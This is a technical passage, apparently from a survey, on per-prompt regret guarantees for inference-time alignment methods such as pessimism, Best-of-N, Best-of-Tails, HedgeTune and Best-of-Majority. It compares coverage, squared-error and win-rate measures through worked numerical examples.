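Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at each individual input for every distribution. Such a method would have to give infinitely long ranges at every input that has zero probability, as any exact combination of continuous measurements does. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a version that also applies to predicting categories. With ten categories and 95% coverage, the predicted set must contain at least 9.5 of them on average at such inputs, so it rules out almost nothing.

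The argument resembles the one for the missing prompt. A region around the patient's measurements can be so small that the dataset almost certainly contains nobody from it. If the outcomes there are changed to some distant value, the data look the same and the method gives the same range, but that range has to include the distant value 95% of the time. Because the value could be anything, no finite range is enough.

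### How far the comparison with conformal prediction holds

Unlike blood-pressure measurements, prompts are strings of text, and a given string can have positive probability. Vovk notes that the impossibility doesn't apply in that case, because if the same input recurs often enough, a method can rely on that input's data alone. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) likewise treats discrete inputs as the opposite extreme from the setting of the impossibility results. A per-prompt guarantee is therefore possible for a greeting that thousands of users type. But for a prompt with probability one in a million, collecting 100 examples would take about 100 million independent draws, so the impossibility is a good guide in practice.

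Coverage also isn't the same as regret, which is a difference between two expected rewards. Results about averages are a closer match, and *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites several proofs of similar impossibility results for the mean or median outcome at a given input. Rewards have a known maximum, so the counterpart of an infinite range is the trivial bound that regret is at most R_max.

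The biggest difference is that the impossibility result concerns guarantees for every distribution, whereas theorems about learning from preferences assume more. If the true reward function belongs to a known class whose parameters are shared across prompts (realizability), data on one prompt can carry information about another. Similar assumptions help in conformal prediction. Vovk mentions useful methods with conditional coverage for a linear model with Gaussian noise, and Lei and Wasserman obtain conditional coverage in the limit of infinite data if the distribution is smooth enough. A guarantee for an unseen prompt therefore depends on the assumption that links that prompt to those in the data.

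The impossibility result also does not contradict the theorem for pessimism, because that theorem takes ε²(x) as given. It is difficult to show from data that ε²(x) is small on an unseen prompt.

A guarantee on average coverage can still imply a weaker guarantee for most inputs. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) applies Markov's inequality to coverage. By this inequality, a method with 95% average coverage must have at least 80% coverage on at least three quarters of inputs. For 95% of inputs, the same formula guarantees only that coverage is at least zero, so it does not contradict the impossibility result.

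Colombo derives a stronger guarantee from the variance of coverage across inputs, using Cantelli's inequality, a relative of Markov's. On four standard datasets, the estimated variance was between about 0.007 and 0.015. A variance of 0.009, if exact, would guarantee at least 54% coverage on 95% of inputs.

Cantelli's inequality also applies to regret, and it allows negative values. If V is the variance of regret across prompts, the share of prompts whose regret exceeds the average by at least s is at most V/(V + s²). For the uneven algorithm, V is 0.0078, so at most 1% of prompts can have a regret of 0.9 or more. That limit equals the true share, while Markov's inequality gave a limit of 2.1%. Estimating V is harder than estimating an average. It requires true rewards for a sample of prompts, and enough responses to each prompt to separate real differences between prompts from chance.

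### Guarantees for groups of prompts

An intermediate guarantee requires low average regret within each of several groups of prompts. Vovk gives the example of a method that errs for 10% of men and no women, so that its advertised error rate of 5% is right for neither. He fixes this by sorting the data into categories and calibrating the method separately in each. This works for any distribution, because each category contains multiple examples even if no input recurs. Lei and Wasserman do the same with small regions of similar inputs.

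The idea carries over to regret. A developer could divide prompts into coding, medical, legal and other questions before collecting data. Within a category, the prompts are still independent draws from a single distribution, so an averaged theorem applies to each category separately. But a category with 1% of the prompts has only 1% of the comparisons, so its regret bound is ten times larger than the bound for the full dataset if coverage is the same. Requiring all the bounds to hold at once loosens them much less. With 100 categories, it adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the term log(|Π|/δ).

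A developer who trains one reward model on all the data gets a similar result. Since squared errors are never negative, the average of ε²(x) within a category that makes up a share p of prompts is at most 1/p times the overall average. For p = 0.01, the bound on average squared error grows by a factor of 100 and the regret bound by a factor of 10. The actual errors may be spread much more evenly across categories than in this worst case.

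Each group's guarantee is still an average, so regret can be high on some prompts in the group even when the average is low. Smaller groups reduce this problem, but they also have less data.

Barber and colleagues prove that, for continuous inputs, avoiding the choice of groups by covering every possible group above a certain size is essentially no better than raising the average coverage. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients, a method can aim for 99.5% overall, since even if all its errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. This makes the ranges much wider, and no method can make them substantially narrower while keeping the guarantee.

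If regret is never negative and averages A over the prompt distribution, then the average regret on any group with a share s of the prompts is at most A/s. For this crude bound to guarantee that every group with 10% of the prompts stays below a target, the overall average must be ten times smaller than the target. If the bound on the overall average shrinks like 1/√n with n samples, that takes about 100 times as much data as getting the overall average down to the target.

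Between the extremes of a few fixed categories and all possible groups, what can be guaranteed depends on how flexible the collection of groups is. Barber and colleagues measure this flexibility by the collection's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every subset. The method they give uses the widest range required by any sufficiently large group containing the new input. Within the limits of its design, it does nearly as well as if the distribution were known when the VC dimension is far below δn/log² n, where n is the number of calibration examples and δ is now the smallest group share. If the VC dimension, in a slightly stronger sense, is at least 2n + 2, and the guarantee must also hold for exchangeable data, no method does substantially better than raising the overall coverage.

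For prompts, a natural collection of groups would be all balls of similar prompts in some numerical representation. With 1,000 features, balls have a VC dimension of 1,001. If each group must contain at least 1% of prompts, the favorable result would need many more than 30 million examples, because δn/log² n only reaches 1,001 at about that number, ignoring constants.

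## Should an algorithm's settings differ from prompt to prompt?

In theory, an algorithm's settings should differ from prompt to prompt. The best β for inference-time pessimism can differ between two prompts by a factor of 100 or more, and a compromise value can work badly for both. But the best β depends on C(x) and ε²(x), which are unknown when the prompt arrives. The methods that adapt to each prompt mostly use the reward model's scores, which don't show where the reward model is wrong.

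### The cost of sharing β

The regret bound for pessimism contains two terms that depend on β:

β C(x) + ε²(x)/β

On a single prompt, this sum is smallest at β = √(ε²(x)/C(x)), where it equals 2√(C(x)·ε²(x)). A developer who sets β separately for each prompt therefore gets an average of

2 × average of √(C(x)·ε²(x))

With one β for all prompts, the average of the sum is β times the average of C(x), plus the average of ε²(x) divided by β. The best shared β is the square root of the average of ε²(x) over the average of C(x), and it gives

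2 × √(average of C(x) × average of ε²(x))

Apart from the factor of 2, these are the two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that separates C(x) from ε²(x) in the averaged bound. Sharing β across prompts therefore increases the bound by the gap between the two sides, up to the same factor. The gap is zero only if ε²(x)/C(x) is the same on every prompt, which means every prompt has the same best β.

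Small mismatches in β increase the sum only a little. A β that is k times too large or too small multiplies the sum by (k + 1/k)/2, which is 1.25 for k = 2 and 5.05 for k = 10.

Suppose there are two equally likely prompts. Prompt A has C = 1 and ε² = 0.04, and prompt B has C = 100 and ε² = 0.0004. The best β is 0.2 for A and 0.002 for B, which makes the sum 0.4 on each prompt. The best shared β is 0.02, which is ten times too small for A and ten times too large for B, and it raises the sum to 2.02 on each.

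These figures are upper bounds with the constants dropped, not measured regrets. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 2.02 gives no information, so it doesn't show that sharing β does any harm. To find the regret itself, we need to specify the responses:

- On A, the base policy gives an ordinary response 96% of the time, with a true reward and a score of 0.8. Otherwise it gives a worthless response that the reward model scores 1. The comparator is the base policy.
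- On B, the base policy gives a correct response 1% of the time, with a true reward of 1 and a score of 0.8. All other responses have a reward and a score of 0. The comparator always gives the correct response.

These prompts have the values of C and ε² above. The regret of pessimism's target policy is:

| β | Bound on A | Bound on B | Regret on A | Regret on B | Averaged regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
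| 0.2 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 0.02 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 0.002 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.38 |

Prompt A needs a large β to keep the policy away from the overvalued response, while prompt B needs a small β to let the policy concentrate on a rare correct response. Setting β to 0.2 on A and 0.002 on B gives an averaged regret of 0.015. If both prompts share one β, the averaged regret is at least 0.38, and the policy reaches 0.38 only by always giving the worthless response on A.

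Best-of-N has the same problem with N. On A, every draw after the first makes the worthless response more likely to be selected. On B, it takes about 500 draws to have a 99% chance of finding a correct response.

### Why the scores are not enough

Computing C(x) requires knowing the comparator, and computing ε²(x) requires knowing the true rewards. Huang, Block and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know the N at which overoptimization begins, "especially on a per-prompt basis".

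More draws don't solve this. Another prompt, A′, could have the same base policy and scores as A, but with a true reward of 1 for the response that scores 1. The reward model is perfect on A′, so β should be as small as possible there. Any rule that sets β from the draws and their scores must treat A and A′ identically. Choosing 0.2 gives a regret of 0.18 on A′ against a policy that always gives the excellent response, while choosing 0.002 gives a regret of 0.77 on A.

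An adaptive method therefore needs more than the scores on the current prompt. It can use true rewards from other prompts, or it can assume that the pattern of the scores indicates how wrong they are.

Knowing only ε²(x) would help somewhat. Setting β = ε(x) makes the sum ε(x) × (C(x) + 1). This is the best possible sum when C(x) = 1, but it grows with C(x) instead of √C(x). The sum is 0.4 on A and 2.02 on B.

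### Tuning on prompts with known rewards

The usual practice is to tune one value on prompts where true rewards are available, as Huang, Block and colleagues did in their experiments. When they varied β with Mistral-7B as the base policy, pessimism led to less overoptimization than Best-of-N across a range of values, but avoiding overoptimization entirely typically required tuning.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) follows a similar procedure for methods that steer a response while the model is writing it. For each method and evaluation setting, the researchers try several values of 1/β on validation data and keep the one that performs best before reward hacking sets in. They use 0.5 for ARGS and 1.5 for CD. They suspect that ARGS needs the lower value because its reward model was trained on complete responses but has to score partial ones. Their own method also limits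 the reward separately for each prompt, so part of it adapts to the prompt, but they tune the overall limit on validation data too.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that replaces this trial and error. It takes a sample of responses with both scores and true rewards, converts each score to a percentile, and solves for the setting at which expected true reward stops rising. It can tune soft Best-of-N, which draws N responses and picks one with probability proportional to an exponential of its score. At the best temperature, the true rewards and score percentiles of the chosen responses have zero covariance. While the covariance is still positive, higher-scoring responses tend to be better, so favoring them more strongly raises expected true reward.

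HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected true reward either moves in one direction as the setting increases or has a single turning point. The paper states this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if its score is between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward of Best-of-N then rises from 0.09 at N = 1 to 0.71 at N = 22, falls to 0.10 at N = 1,000, and rises again to 0.99 at N = 50,000. The theorem holds if true reward itself rises and then falls as the score increases. Without such a condition, HedgeTune can settle on the wrong turning point.

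One of the paper's experiments used 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The experimenters made the reward model wrong only on the top-scoring responses, where its scores fell as true reward rose. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft Best-of-N with the best temperature earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary Best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onward. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger one, which served as the true reward, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In this test, they looked for one setting per trained reward model.

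The natural way to use HedgeTune is to calibrate a setting that carries over to other prompts. Calibrating it separately on every new prompt would defeat its purpose, because a developer with true rewards for a large sample of responses to a prompt could simply return the best of them. A setting shared across prompts optimizes average true reward, not true reward on each prompt.

Tuning β separately for each category of prompt is a reasonable compromise. If the best β for every prompt in a category is within a factor of 2 of the category's β, using the category's β raises the β-dependent part of the bound by at most 25%. The developer needs true rewards for some prompts in each category, but not for each new prompt.

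### Best-of-Tails adjusts caution to the pattern of scores

Hsu and colleagues take the other route and infer the right degree of caution from the scores. Their algorithm, Best-of-Tails, draws N responses and picks one at random with weights

w = (1 + (α − 1) r̂/τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where scores run from 0 to 1 and τ is a temperature. As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential, as in soft Best-of-N. At α = 2 they are linear in the score, which favors the highest scores much less. If τ = 0.1, a response that scores 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under exponential weights, but only 1.7 times under linear ones.

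The algorithm chooses α separately for each prompt from the "tail" of the scores. In this paper, a heavy tail means that many responses score close to the maximum, and a light tail means that few do. To measure it, the algorithm takes the K highest scores, where K is about √N, and calculates the Hill estimate, a standard statistic for the tail of a distribution:

κ̂ = average over the top K of log((1 − next score below the top K)/(1 − score))

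It then sets α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant. For example, when N = 9, K = 3 and κ₀ = 0.1, top-four scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90 give κ̂ = 1.7 and α = 1.94. Top-four scores of 0.55, 0.53, 0.52 and 0.50 give κ̂ = 0.07 and α = 1.41.

The justification starts from the bound mentioned earlier, which compares both policies with the base policy. With π_w for the policy that the weights aim at, it is

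per-prompt regret ≤ 2R_max D − G + √(C(x) − 1) (ε(x) + s(x)) + ε(x) √C(π_w; x)

D is the total variation distance between π_w and the policy obtained with only N draws. G is π_w's improvement in expected score over the base policy, and s(x) is the root-mean-square score. The third term doesn't depend on the weights, so with enough draws, choosing the weights means trading off a larger gain G against a smaller penalty ε(x) √C(π_w; x). Hsu and colleagues conclude that light tails favor exponential weights, which are better at picking out rare high scores, and that heavy tails favor linear ones.

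The argument for heavy tails relies on the penalty for exponential weights growing like 1/τ² as the temperature τ falls, but this growth rate comes from a series expansion that is accurate only for temperatures well above 1. At τ = 0.1, the expansion gives an extra penalty of 25 ε(x)/κ, where κ is the true value that κ̂ estimates, while the exact integral gives about 1.1 ε(x)/κ. With the exact value, exponential weights have the smaller bound under heavy tails unless ε(x) is above about 0.5, which would mean a very inaccurate reward model. The right degree of caution therefore still depends on ε(x), but the rule for α doesn't use it, so Best-of-Tails would choose the same α on prompts A and A′.

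The algorithm adapts only partly to each prompt. The temperature τ is the same for all prompts, and in the main experiments κ₀ is the median of κ̂ across the test prompts. About half the prompts therefore get an α above 1.5 even if the reward model is perfect, and the α for one prompt depends on the other prompts in the set. The estimate κ̂ is also noisy, with a relative standard error of about 1/√K, or 38% for N = 50 and 18% for N = 1,024. Hsu and colleagues caution that it may be unreliable for N below 50.

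The experiments tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three base policies and four reward models, drawing up to 1,024 responses per prompt from a pool of 4,096. They also used 805 open-ended prompts from AlpacaFarm, where a separate reward model supplied the true reward. Best-of-N and soft Best-of-N often lost true reward at large N, and pessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails beat both Best-of-N and pessimism on MATH with Mistral-7B and GEMMA-RM, matched Best-of-N on MMLU with Llama-3-3B and LLAMA-RM, and behaved like pessimism on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B and GEMMA-RM. These results are averages over prompts, so they show that the rule helps on these tasks overall but not that it chooses well on each prompt.

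The comparison with pessimism may also be uneven. The formulas of Hsu and colleagues omit the threshold λ, below which pessimism drops responses, and instead divide the weights by their total. In the earlier example with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, pessimism with β = 0.1 picks the top response 62.5% of the time. Best-of-Tails with α = 2 and τ = 0.1 picks it 36% of the time, and no temperature raises this above 37.5%. If the experiments used the same formula for pessimism, they tested a version that favors high-scoring responses less strongly than the original, which could explain some of its early plateau.

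### Dividing a sampling budget among prompts

Other methods vary N to save computation. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *ABoN*, consider a batch of prompts with a fixed total number of draws. Their method has two stages:

1. Draw d responses to each prompt, score them, and estimate the distribution of scores by placing a small bell curve around each one.
2. Use these estimates to predict how much the highest score on each prompt would rise with further draws. Assign the remaining draws one at a time, each to the prompt with the largest predicted rise.

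Each further draw on a prompt raises its expected highest score by less than the one before, so assigning draws greedily is optimal if the estimates are right. The method needs only two rounds of generation, and the draws within each round can run in parallel. An earlier alternative, from Damani and colleagues in 2024, trains a separate model to predict the gain from more draws, but that model needs retraining whenever the language model or the type of prompt changes.

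Varying the number of draws by prompt can raise the expected score. Suppose responses score 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is 95% on one prompt and 5% on another. If the developer draws 25 responses to each prompt and keeps the best one for each, the expected total score is 1.72. If the developer instead draws 10 responses to each prompt, then uses the other 30 draws on whichever prompt has no response that scored 1, the expected total rises to 1.87.

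Raman and colleagues tested 12 pairs of language models and reward models on batches of five AlpacaEval prompts, with an average of 120 draws per prompt, 90 of them in the first stage. They counted how often the adaptive method achieved a higher total score than a fixed 120 draws for every prompt. The median win rate across batches was between 0.54 and 0.62, depending on the pair, where 0.50 means no difference. The advantage generally grew with batch size.

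They also estimate that the method matches a uniform allocation of about 150 draws per prompt, which suggests a 20% saving. The actual saving is probably smaller, because even a plain 120 draws would score about 131 on their measure on a single prompt. The measure adds up the chances of matching each uniform allocation from 1 to 240 draws, and 120 draws beat N other draws with probability 120/(120 + N).

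The method maximizes the reward model's total score over the batch. A lower score on one prompt is acceptable if the total rises, and prompts with widely spread scores count for more. If the reward model overvalues some rare responses to a prompt, the first stage may find one and cause the method to allocate more draws to that prompt, where searching does the most harm. The method saves computation when the reward model is reliable, but it doesn't protect against overoptimization. Raman and colleagues also note that it suits single prompts less well, since it needs a batch to divide the budget among.

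A method could in principle combine the two kinds of adaptation. Hsu and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts with light tails, and taking more draws and keeping the cautious weights on prompts with heavy tails. The per-prompt theorems for Best-of-N and pessimism assume that the developer fixes N in advance. Sriraman and Block leave open whether similar guarantees hold when the algorithm decides how to sample as it goes.

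## Do the per-prompt results depend on how quality is measured?

Yes, and the choice of algorithm also depends on how quality is measured. If quality means expected reward, Best-of-N falls short of the best achievable regret on some prompts, while inference-time pessimism achieves it. If quality means the chance of beating another response, a well-tuned Best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and a chi-squared penalty can do much worse. If an algorithm may submit several answers, the method proven optimal first discards rare answers.

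### What a unit of reward means

A reward model fitted to preference data may be off by a different constant on each prompt. These constants don't affect rankings or regret, but they do affect squared error, as does the scale of the scores.

A reward model that gives every response to the blue-sky prompt half its true reward ranks the three responses perfectly, so Best-of-N with a large N returns the best one. But its ε²(x) is 0.113, worse than the 0.085 of the original reward model, which gives its top score to the wrong answer. Subtracting the best constant from each model's errors lowers the two figures to 0.016 and 0.083. This puts the models in the right order, but the model with the perfect ranking still has a positive error.

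Averaging regret over prompts also requires a unit of reward to mean the same thing on every prompt, which a bound on a single prompt does not. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that the judge prefers the better response. The gap therefore reflects how consistently judges choose, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. Suppose judges prefer a greeting without a typo 95% of the time, but prefer the right drug dose to a wrong one only 60% of the time, because few of them know the right dose. The reward gaps are 2.9 and 0.4, so averaged regret treats the typo as about seven times as bad as the wrong dose.

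### Win rate, pairwise error and E_M

In a paper for the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Sriraman and Block argue that expected reward is often the wrong target. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between responses and judge chatbots the same way, so responses may have no meaningful true reward beyond their ranking.

They use the win rate instead. A policy's win rate on a prompt is the chance that its response has a higher true reward than a response from the base policy, with ties counting as half. On the blue-sky prompt, the individual responses have these win rates:

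| Response | Base policy | Comparator | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁: short, correct | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| y₂: full, correct | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| y₃: very long, wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The comparator's win rate against the base policy is 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.71. The base policy's win rate against itself is necessarily 0.5, so its win-rate regret is 0.71 − 0.5 = 0.21.

Win rates run from 0 to 1 on every prompt, and their average is the chance of winning on a random prompt. This makes them easier to average than rewards, but they don't measure how much better one response is than another. If all the responses to a prompt are almost equally good, the best of them can still have a win rate close to 1.

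The matching measure of reward-model error is the pairwise error ε_pw(x) introduced earlier, the rate at which r̂ and r* rank pairs of responses differently, with one-sided ties counting as half. On the blue-sky prompt, r̂ wrongly ranks y₃ above both other responses and is otherwise right. It therefore errs when exactly one response in a pair is y₃, so ε_pw(x) = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The model that halves every reward has a pairwise error of zero.

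For coverage, Sriraman and Block use the E_M-divergence:

E_M(x) = sum over responses of max(0, π*(y | x) − M π_ref(y | x))

On the blue-sky prompt, only y₂ can contribute to E_M(x), which is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for M = 1, 0.2 for M = 1.5, and zero for M ≥ 2, because C∞(x) is 2.

E_M(x) is much less sensitive than C(x) to a few extreme ratios. Suppose a comparator gives 99% of its responses about twice as often as the base policy does, and the other 1% a million times as often. Then C(x) is about 10,000, but E_100(x) is 0.01. Ignoring that 1% of responses can lower the win rate by at most 0.01, so E_100(x) is more informative than C(x) here.

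### Best-of-N is close to optimal for win rate

The proof of the upper bound for Best-of-N shows that, for any M of at least 1,

win-rate regret ≤ E_M(x) + (M + N) ε_pw(x) + ½ exp(−N/M)

The argument follows the one for expected reward. E_M(x) and the exponential term account for the regret from imitating the comparator by capped rejection sampling, and the middle term accounts for ranking errors, which Best-of-N can magnify at most N-fold.

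The earlier prompt with a good response, a useless one and a rare overvalued one has C∞(x) = 16 and a pairwise error of about 0.0001. With M = 16 and N = 74, the bound is 0.014, and the actual win-rate regret of Best-of-N is 0.008.

If only C(x) is known, one can bound E_M(x) above by C(x)/M. The best N then gives a regret of order √(C(x)·ε_pw(x)), up to a logarithmic factor. This has the same form as the limit for expected reward, with pairwise error in place of squared error.

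Sriraman and Block also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm and any ε below 1/2, there exist a true reward, a reward model with pairwise error at most ε, and a comparator for which the win-rate regret is at least a constant times the minimum of M·ε + E_M(x) over all M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this bound up to a logarithm. The theorem assumes that each individual response has probability zero under the base policy. This is an idealization, but a reasonable one for long text.

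The earlier example with 16 equally likely groups, one of which has a true reward of v, shows where such a limit comes from. The pairwise error ε_pw(x) is (1/16) × (15/16), or about 0.059. A response from the good group has a win rate 0.5 higher than any other response. For some choice of the good group, the algorithm has at most a 1/16 chance of finding it, so the regret is at least 0.5 × (15/16), or about 0.47. This is exactly half of 16 × ε_pw(x).

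### Why this doesn't contradict the expected-reward theorems

In the 16-group example, the win-rate regret is 0.47 for any positive v, but the expected-reward regret is (15/16)v, which is less than 0.001 if v = 0.001. The two kinds of theorem bound different losses and assume that different errors are small.

The second difference explains why Best-of-N does better here. In the expected-reward proof, the harmful response has probability 1/(2N), and the reward model overvalues it by √N·ε(x). A small squared error allows this because a mistake can be fairly common if it is small. For N = 74 and ε(x) = 0.01, the response has probability 1/148 and the reward model overvalues it by 0.086.

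Pairwise error doesn't allow this exchange, because a wrong ranking counts in full no matter how close the two rewards are. Wrongly ranking a response of probability 1/148 above all the others adds 0.013 to the pairwise error. If ε_pw(x) is at most 0.0001, any response that r̂ misranks in this way has a probability of at most about 0.00005, and Best-of-N with N = 74 will almost never draw it.

Sriraman and Block conclude that the earlier suboptimality result is an artifact of its assumptions. That is fair if users care only about which response is better, but the earlier result, which concerns expected reward, stands if the size of the difference also matters. With binary rewards the disagreement disappears, because win-rate regret is then exactly half of expected-reward regret.

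### A version of Best-of-N that tolerates large N

Best-of-N still overoptimizes when N is too large. Its win-rate regret on the prompt with the rare overvalued response rises from 0.008 at N = 74 to about 0.32 at N = 10,000.

Sriraman and Block avoid this with the top-1/M rule described earlier. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, it picks at random from the 20 highest-scoring responses. They derive the rule by maximizing expected r̂ with a penalty of R_max times the policy's E_M-divergence from the base policy. The best policy under that penalty is the base policy restricted to responses in the top 1/M of its scores.

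The method never makes a response more than M times as likely as it is under the base policy, regardless of the number of draws. On the same prompt with M = 16, the regret therefore settles at about 0.0008 as N grows. The method needs no rejection sampling or estimate of λ, but it does require choosing M. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary Best-of-N to remain the usual choice when protection against a large N is unnecessary.

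They also prove that the target policy of inference-time pessimism can have a win-rate regret any number of times higher than this method's, even with the best β. Their construction works with these numbers:

| Response | Base policy | True reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best | 0.099 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Worthless | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The pairwise error is 0.002, because the only ranking mistake involves the rare worthless response. A random choice from the top tenth returns the best response 99% of the time and has a regret of 0.0095. Pessimism weights responses by how far they score above a threshold, and the worthless response scores far above the best one. Even with the best β, pessimism returns the worthless response 9% of the time and has a regret of 0.087. Lowering the score of the best response and making the worthless one rarer increases the ratio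 without limit.

Pessimism does almost as badly here in expected reward, with a regret of 0.092. This is consistent with its guarantee, because the scores are so far from the true rewards that √(C(x)·ε²(x)) is 0.41 even after the best constant is subtracted from the errors. The example shows that pessimism needs scores of roughly the right size, and training on comparisons may only get their order right. Replacing each score with the response's win rate under r̂ would solve the problem on this prompt, reducing pessimism's win-rate regret to about 0.010.

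### High win rates with low rewards

A small pairwise error doesn't ensure a small regret in expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove that, for any algorithm, ε_pw(x) and E_M(x) can both be arbitrarily small while the expected-reward regret is arbitrarily large. Their proof scales up the true rewards without limit, but the problem also occurs with rewards between 0 and 1.

Suppose a prompt asks for a difficult proof. The base policy writes a correct proof 1% of the time, a flawed but plausible proof 1% of the time, and something useless otherwise. The true rewards are 1, 0.01 and 0. The reward model scores both proofs 1 and everything else 0. Its only ranking error is not distinguishing the two proofs, so its pairwise error is 0.0001.

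The correct proof has a win rate of 0.995 and the flawed one has 0.985. An algorithm that chooses between them at random has a win-rate regret of 0.005 and an expected-reward regret of 0.495. No algorithm can guarantee better, because the scores don't indicate which proof is correct. Squared error does reflect the problem, since √(C(x)·ε²(x)) is 0.99. Win rate against the base policy is therefore a poor measure of success on hard prompts where nearly all responses are useless.

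Evaluators often compare a model with a stronger opponent instead, as the AlpacaEval benchmark does. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to this case, but the ranking-error term is multiplied by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability of a response to the base policy's. If L is 1,000, the bound of 0.014 in the earlier example becomes useless. L could be far larger, because a strong opponent may write many responses that the base policy almost never would. Sriraman and Block leave open whether the factor is necessary.

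### Submitting several answers

A programmer can run several candidate programs against a set of tests and keep one that passes. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, study tasks like this, in which an algorithm draws N responses and submits up to k of them, and only the best one counts:

regret = highest possible true reward − expected true reward of the best of the k submissions

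They assume that each prompt has a unique best response with a true reward of 1. The comparator always gives this response, so C(x) and C∞(x) both equal 1 divided by that response's probability under the base policy.

Majority voting, which submits the k most frequent responses, can fail even with a perfect reward model. Suppose k = 1, the best response has reward 1 and probability 10%, and the most likely response has reward 0.5 and probability 30%. With enough draws, the vote almost always picks the most likely response, for a regret of 0.5. Weighting the votes by reward doesn't help, since 0.3 × 0.5 is still more than 0.1 × 1.

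Best-of-N, which submits the k highest-scoring responses, still has regret that grows with N on some prompts once N exceeds C(x). This regret is of order √(N·ε²(x)/k) until it reaches a constant.

Best-of-Majority combines the two methods:

1. Draw N responses and count how often each one occurs.
2. Discard every response whose share of the draws is below a threshold α.
3. Submit the k remaining responses with the highest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than k.

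With α = 3/(4C(x)) and N of at least 16 C(x) log(k C(x)/ε²(x)), Di and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ ε_opt(x) + constant × √(C(x)·ε²(x)/k)

where ε_opt(x) is the reward model's error on the best response. The threshold is low enough that the best response, with probability 1/C(x), almost certainly survives. It is also high enough to remove responses with a probability below 1/(4C(x)), where the reward model could be very wrong without much effect on ε²(x).

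The factor of k appears because one good submission is enough. If the best response isn't among the k submissions, the reward model r̂ must have scored all k at least as high as the best response. For all k to be bad, r̂ must make k separate large mistakes on fairly common responses, and these add up in ε²(x). With C(x) = 16 and ε(x) = 0.01, the square-root term, ignoring its constant, is 0.04 for one submission and 0.02 for four.

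The matching lower bound requires C(x) to be at least 2k. The main construction uses 2k responses, each with probability 1/C(x) and the same top score. One has a true reward of 1, and the others fall short by √(C(x)·ε²(x)/(2k − 1)). For some choice of the best response, an algorithm with k submissions misses it at least half the time. A second construction shows that the ε_opt(x) term is also unavoidable, so extra submissions stop helping much once k exceeds about C(x)·ε²(x)/ε_opt²(x).

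This doesn't prove that Best-of-N is worse when N is well chosen, because at N close to C(x) its lower bound is about the same as the limit for any algorithm. Di and colleagues conjecture that no upper bound for Best-of-N can improve with k at the optimal rate.

The theory also relies on counting identical responses, but two long responses are almost never identical, so in the experiments the researchers grouped responses by final answer and averaged the scores within each group. They tested two small Qwen models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME competition problems, with AceMath-7B as the reward model. With the larger model, Best-of-Majority beat both other methods on MATH-500 at every k they tried from 1 to 10, and beat Best-of-N on the other two tasks when k was small. On AIME, Best-of-N tended to get worse as N rose toward 2,000, while Best-of-Majority stayed fairly steady.

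Most of the tests with varying N used a threshold of 0.005, so an answer had to appear at least three times in 500 draws. A fixed threshold like this rules out a correct answer that the model produces only once in a thousand attempts. The theorem avoids this by basing the threshold on C(x), which a developer would rarely know.

### When smoothing helps Best-of-N

Soft Best-of-N, one of the methods that HedgeTune tunes, picks one of its N draws with probability proportional to exp(b·r̂). Aminian and colleagues call the smoothing parameter β, but it is written b here because a larger value means less caution, and β could be mistaken for regularization strength. At b = 0 the method returns a random draw, and as b grows it approaches ordinary Best-of-N. With scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 and b = 10, it picks the top response 72% of the time and the next one 27%.

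Smoothing limits how far the method can move from the base policy. No response becomes more than N/(1 + (N − 1)e^(−b)) times as likely as under the base policy, and this factor never exceeds e^b. For b = 3 and N = 10,000, the factor is at most about 20, compared with 10,000 for Best-of-N.

Aminian and colleagues apply their theory to calibrated rewards, meaning that they replace each response's reward with its win rate against the base policy. They do this for r* and r̂ separately. A policy's expected calibrated true reward is therefore its win rate, and the regret they bound is win-rate regret against the best response. Unlike Sriraman and Block, they measure the reward model's error by the size of its mistakes:

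ε_b(x) = (1/b) log(average of exp(b (r* − r̂)²) over the base policy's responses)

This "tilted" error is close to the mean squared error when b is small and approaches the largest squared error as b grows. On the blue-sky prompt, the calibrated true rewards are 0.35, 0.80 and 0.05, and the calibrated scores are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.95. The tilted error rises from 0.09 for b near zero to 0.58 at b = 10, and approaches 0.81 as b grows further.

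Write C* for 1 divided by the base policy's probability of giving a truly best response, and Ĉ for the same quantity with a top-scoring response. The regret bound is

regret ≤ √ε_b(x) (√Ĉ + √C*) + √(2 log(1 + (Ĉ − 1)/N)) + log(C*)/b

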